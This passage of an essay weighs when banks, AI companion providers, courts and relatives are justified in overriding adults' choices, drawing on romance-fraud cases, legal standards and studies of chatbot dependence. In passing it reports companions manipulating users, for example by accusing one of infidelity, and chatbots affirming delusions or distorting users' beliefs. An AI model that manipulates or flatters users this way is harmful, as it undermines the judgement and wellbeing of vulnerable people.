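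If a mistaken question does one-twentieth as much harm as a well-timed one does good, the provider needs to be only about 5% sure, so even the detector that is right 12% of the time is good enough. If a mistaken call to a relative does twice as much harm as a correct call does good, the provider needs to be about 67% sure, and neither detector is good enough without human review. In a suicidal crisis, a correct alert might save a life. If it does nine times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the provider needs to be only 10% sure.

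Nobody has measured these harms and benefits well enough to calculate a real threshold. The formula also leaves out the harm to everyone whose conversations the software scans, including people it never flags. But it supports Nguyen and colleagues' view that more intrusive responses need stronger evidence, and that software alone should never justify the most serious ones.

### Deception and the damaged bridge

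Even an outsider who is sure that someone is harming themselves may not be justified in stopping them. Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. A soft paternalist accepts this only when the choice isn't voluntary, for example because the person doesn't know an important fact. A hard paternalist would sometimes also override an informed, voluntary choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains soft paternalism with John Stuart Mill's example of someone about to walk across a damaged bridge. If we can't warn them because we don't speak their language, we may hold them back. Once they understand the danger, a soft paternalist would let them cross.

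Stopping a payment to a romance fraudster is usually like holding back the walker. The victim wants to help a partner who doesn't exist, so the payment can't achieve the victim's aim, and stopping it protects that aim.

Overriding an adult's choice is harder to justify once the bank has explained the danger. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Romance scam victim determined to transfer funds despite bank’s warnings* describes Vern, a New Zealander whose bank had warned him and blocked his overseas transfers. He moved $26,000 to another bank and kept trusting the fraudster even after that bank warned him too. The scheme, which handles complaints against banks, found that he had understood the risks and that banks don't have to prevent unwise decisions. But it also found that his bank should have reviewed his accounts when his son phoned to say he was still involved in the scam.

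Vern had heard the warning but didn't believe it. One could argue that he was still mistaken about the danger, so the bank could hold him back. However, if disbelieving a warning made a choice involuntary, people could lose the right to decide whenever they disagreed with an expert. It seems reasonable to hold a payment briefly when strong evidence suggests the partner is fake, because the customer can check that evidence in the meantime, but that doesn't justify controlling someone's money indefinitely.

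Some victims aren't deceived. Narooma News quotes a Ms Sundstrom, who had seen several people keep paying even though they were "completely aware" it was a scam, because they valued the connection so much. Soft paternalism gives a bank no reason to stop them for their own sake, although the bank may still refuse to send money to a criminal.

### When the user knows it is an AI

Most users of AI companions know they are talking to an AI, so deception about the partner's identity can't justify overriding their choice. The justification has to be manipulation, lost capacity, danger to life or harm to others.

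Manipulation can distort a choice without any lie about identity. One woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had a companion that accused her of being unfaithful and repeatedly made her explain herself. But the obvious remedy is to make the companion stop, which doesn't require restricting her. Many users also invite the AI's influence. Anthropic found that when people handed over their judgement to Claude, they usually asked it what to do, and Claude complied.

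Chatbots can lead users into delusions by affirming imaginary ideas, according to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. But an outsider can question one false belief without taking over the user's other decisions.

Outsiders have a stronger reason to step in when an adult has lost the capacity to choose, but they would need evidence about that individual. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating intense chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. If someone can't stop, continuing may not be a free choice. But Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that a review of 12 studies found no good evidence of a distinct addiction. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance isn't a disorder in itself. Use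 becomes a problem when someone loses control of it, lets it crowd out other priorities or continues despite real harm.

Danger to life can justify acting before anyone knows whether a choice is voluntary. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose view is discussed in *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980), allowed the state to intervene temporarily to find out. If someone plans to kill themselves that evening, a friend can stay with them and get help before knowing whether they are thinking clearly.

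Outsiders can act when a user threatens a former partner or neglects a child, even if the user freely chose the relationship with the AI. This isn't paternalism, because the aim is to protect someone other than the user.

### Autonomy or earlier protection?

Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, sets out two objections to overriding people's choices. The first is that allowing it tends to do more harm than good in the long run. The second is that it violates a right to autonomy even when the results are good. Thaddeus Pope, who defends hard paternalism, lists further objections, including that people are the best judges of their own lives and that they develop by making choices.

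The best-judge argument is persuasive for AI companions because outsiders know little about what the user gets from them. A relative of the Reddit member whose companion helped them drink less might see only someone who talks to a phone all evening. Nguyen and colleagues also ask who decides how people should divide their intimacy between humans and AI, especially when they have few other sources of support.

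People who think a relative may hear about their conversations might stop confiding in the AI or move to a service that doesn't monitor them, so alerts could miss the people who most need help. The chats also contain secrets about partners and relatives who never agreed to monitoring.

Those who favour earlier protection can reply that waiting for an emergency lets preventable harm grow. The Carnegie Mellon researchers Lindahl describes want to find the right moment to intervene before serious harm occurs. Possible interventions include warning the user or changing how the chatbot responds.

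They can also question whether users judge an AI's influence well at the time. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations in which Claude could have distorted the user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. When users seemed to have acted on Claude's words, for example by sending a message it had drafted, their ratings fell below average, and some wrote things like "I should have listened to my intuition". But people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations highly, so users can't rely on regret as a warning either.

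These findings are a good reason not to treat a user's satisfaction as proof that all is well. But they come from people who chose to rate conversations, and they show only that some people misjudge some exchanges. That is enough to justify asking users how they are doing, or making the AI encourage them to decide for themselves, but not telling their families or cutting off their access to the AI, particularly since suddenly losing a companion can cause grief.

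### What the law requires

Adults have strong legal protection against others taking over their decisions. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, others must assume that adults can decide for themselves, and an unwise decision doesn't prove that they can't. People lack capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to make a particular decision, because they can't understand, remember or weigh the relevant information, or can't communicate a choice.

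Because the test applies to one decision at a time, a woman who believes that her companion suffers when she is away may still be able to manage her money. The young man whose chatbot agreed that all chemicals were poisons may have been unable to weigh the facts about his medication but still able to choose his friends. English courts can also protect adults who have capacity if someone else is coercing or unduly influencing them. That could help some victims of romance fraud, but it's unclear whether a court would treat pressure from a chatbot the same way.

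The table compares how sure different outsiders must be. The standard for New Zealand banks comes from the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank not responsible for payments made to scammer* (2021).

| Who acts | What they need | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A New Zealand bank | Red flags that indicate a "real possibility" of a scam | The bank should act on them |
| A British bank | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | It can hold a transfer for up to four business days |
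| A Chinese companion service | A clear threat to the user's life or health | It must contact the guardian or emergency contact |
| A Californian chatbot operator, from July 2027 | A credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child | It must notify a linked parent, or possibly just offer a direct route to a crisis line |
| An English court | Proof that the adult more likely than not lacks capacity for the decision | It can decide in the person's best interests |

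A bank needs the least evidence because it only has to follow up a warning sign, while a court needs much more before it takes over a person's decision. Singapore's restriction orders are an exception, because police can impose one on a capable adult without going to court, though only as a last resort.

Parents don't normally have to prove that a young child lacks capacity before limiting an app. Providers also set stricter rules for minors. OpenAI's system card says its thresholds for emotional reliance are more restrictive for under-18s, and its model shouldn't engage in romantic role-play with them. The company applies these rules to anyone it predicts is under 18, so it will mistakenly treat some adults as minors. Those adults should have a quick way to correct the mistake.

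The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to share information without consent when this is necessary to protect someone's life. For health information, the exception applies only if the person is unable to consent. A company therefore has a firmer basis for contacting a friend if the user agreed to it in advance, as with Trusted Contact.

### Can the provider judge fairly?

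The provider has the best evidence, but its interests can conflict with the user's. The heaviest users in the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT tended to fare worst, so a company that earns more from heavy use has a reason to demand strong evidence before calling that use harmful.

Lawsuits, however, might push the company to restrict many users who are doing well, since a user who loses a helpful companion is less likely to sue than a bereaved family is. A California court has combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding.

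A provider can also change the companion itself. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) argues that it is wrong for a company to be able to rewrite a user's companion without having to answer to the user within the relationship. A user can feel wronged in this way even when the change is made for safety. The provider could at least explain what it changed and let the user appeal to a person.

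Information about who is lonely or dependent can also help companies sell things. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a company could use such signals to keep people engaged. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) proposes banning undisclosed promotion in emotional conversations with chatbots. A similar rule could stop providers from using safety data for marketing, and outside auditors could check whether they obey it. The auditors would need to be independent of the providers, and experts in this field can have ties to them. One of the lead researchers on the study by Nguyen and colleagues, for example, sits on OpenAI's expert council on wellbeing, as the paper discloses.

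### When the contact is the danger

An alert can also reach someone who is harming the user. A controlling husband could insist that his wife name him as her contact, then check her phone to make sure she hasn't removed him. If she tells an AI that she feels trapped and wants to die, he may receive a notice that suicide came up. The notice won't show him what she wrote, but he will know that she has been confiding in the AI, and he may demand to read the conversation.

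The option to remove a contact is little help to a user who is afraid to use it. A provider could ask the user during the conversation whether it is safe to notify the contact, and offer a crisis service or a different contact if it isn't. It could also let users replace a contact without telling the old one. Reviewers should look for signs of abuse before sending a notice, because the general rule that a relative can help may be wrong when there is abuse.

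A controlling partner might also be the first to contact the provider. He could report that his wife is dependent on a chatbot and ask the provider to close her account, even though the chatbot is the only place where she can talk about leaving him. The provider should check such a report, but it shouldn't accept his description as proof or tell him what it finds.
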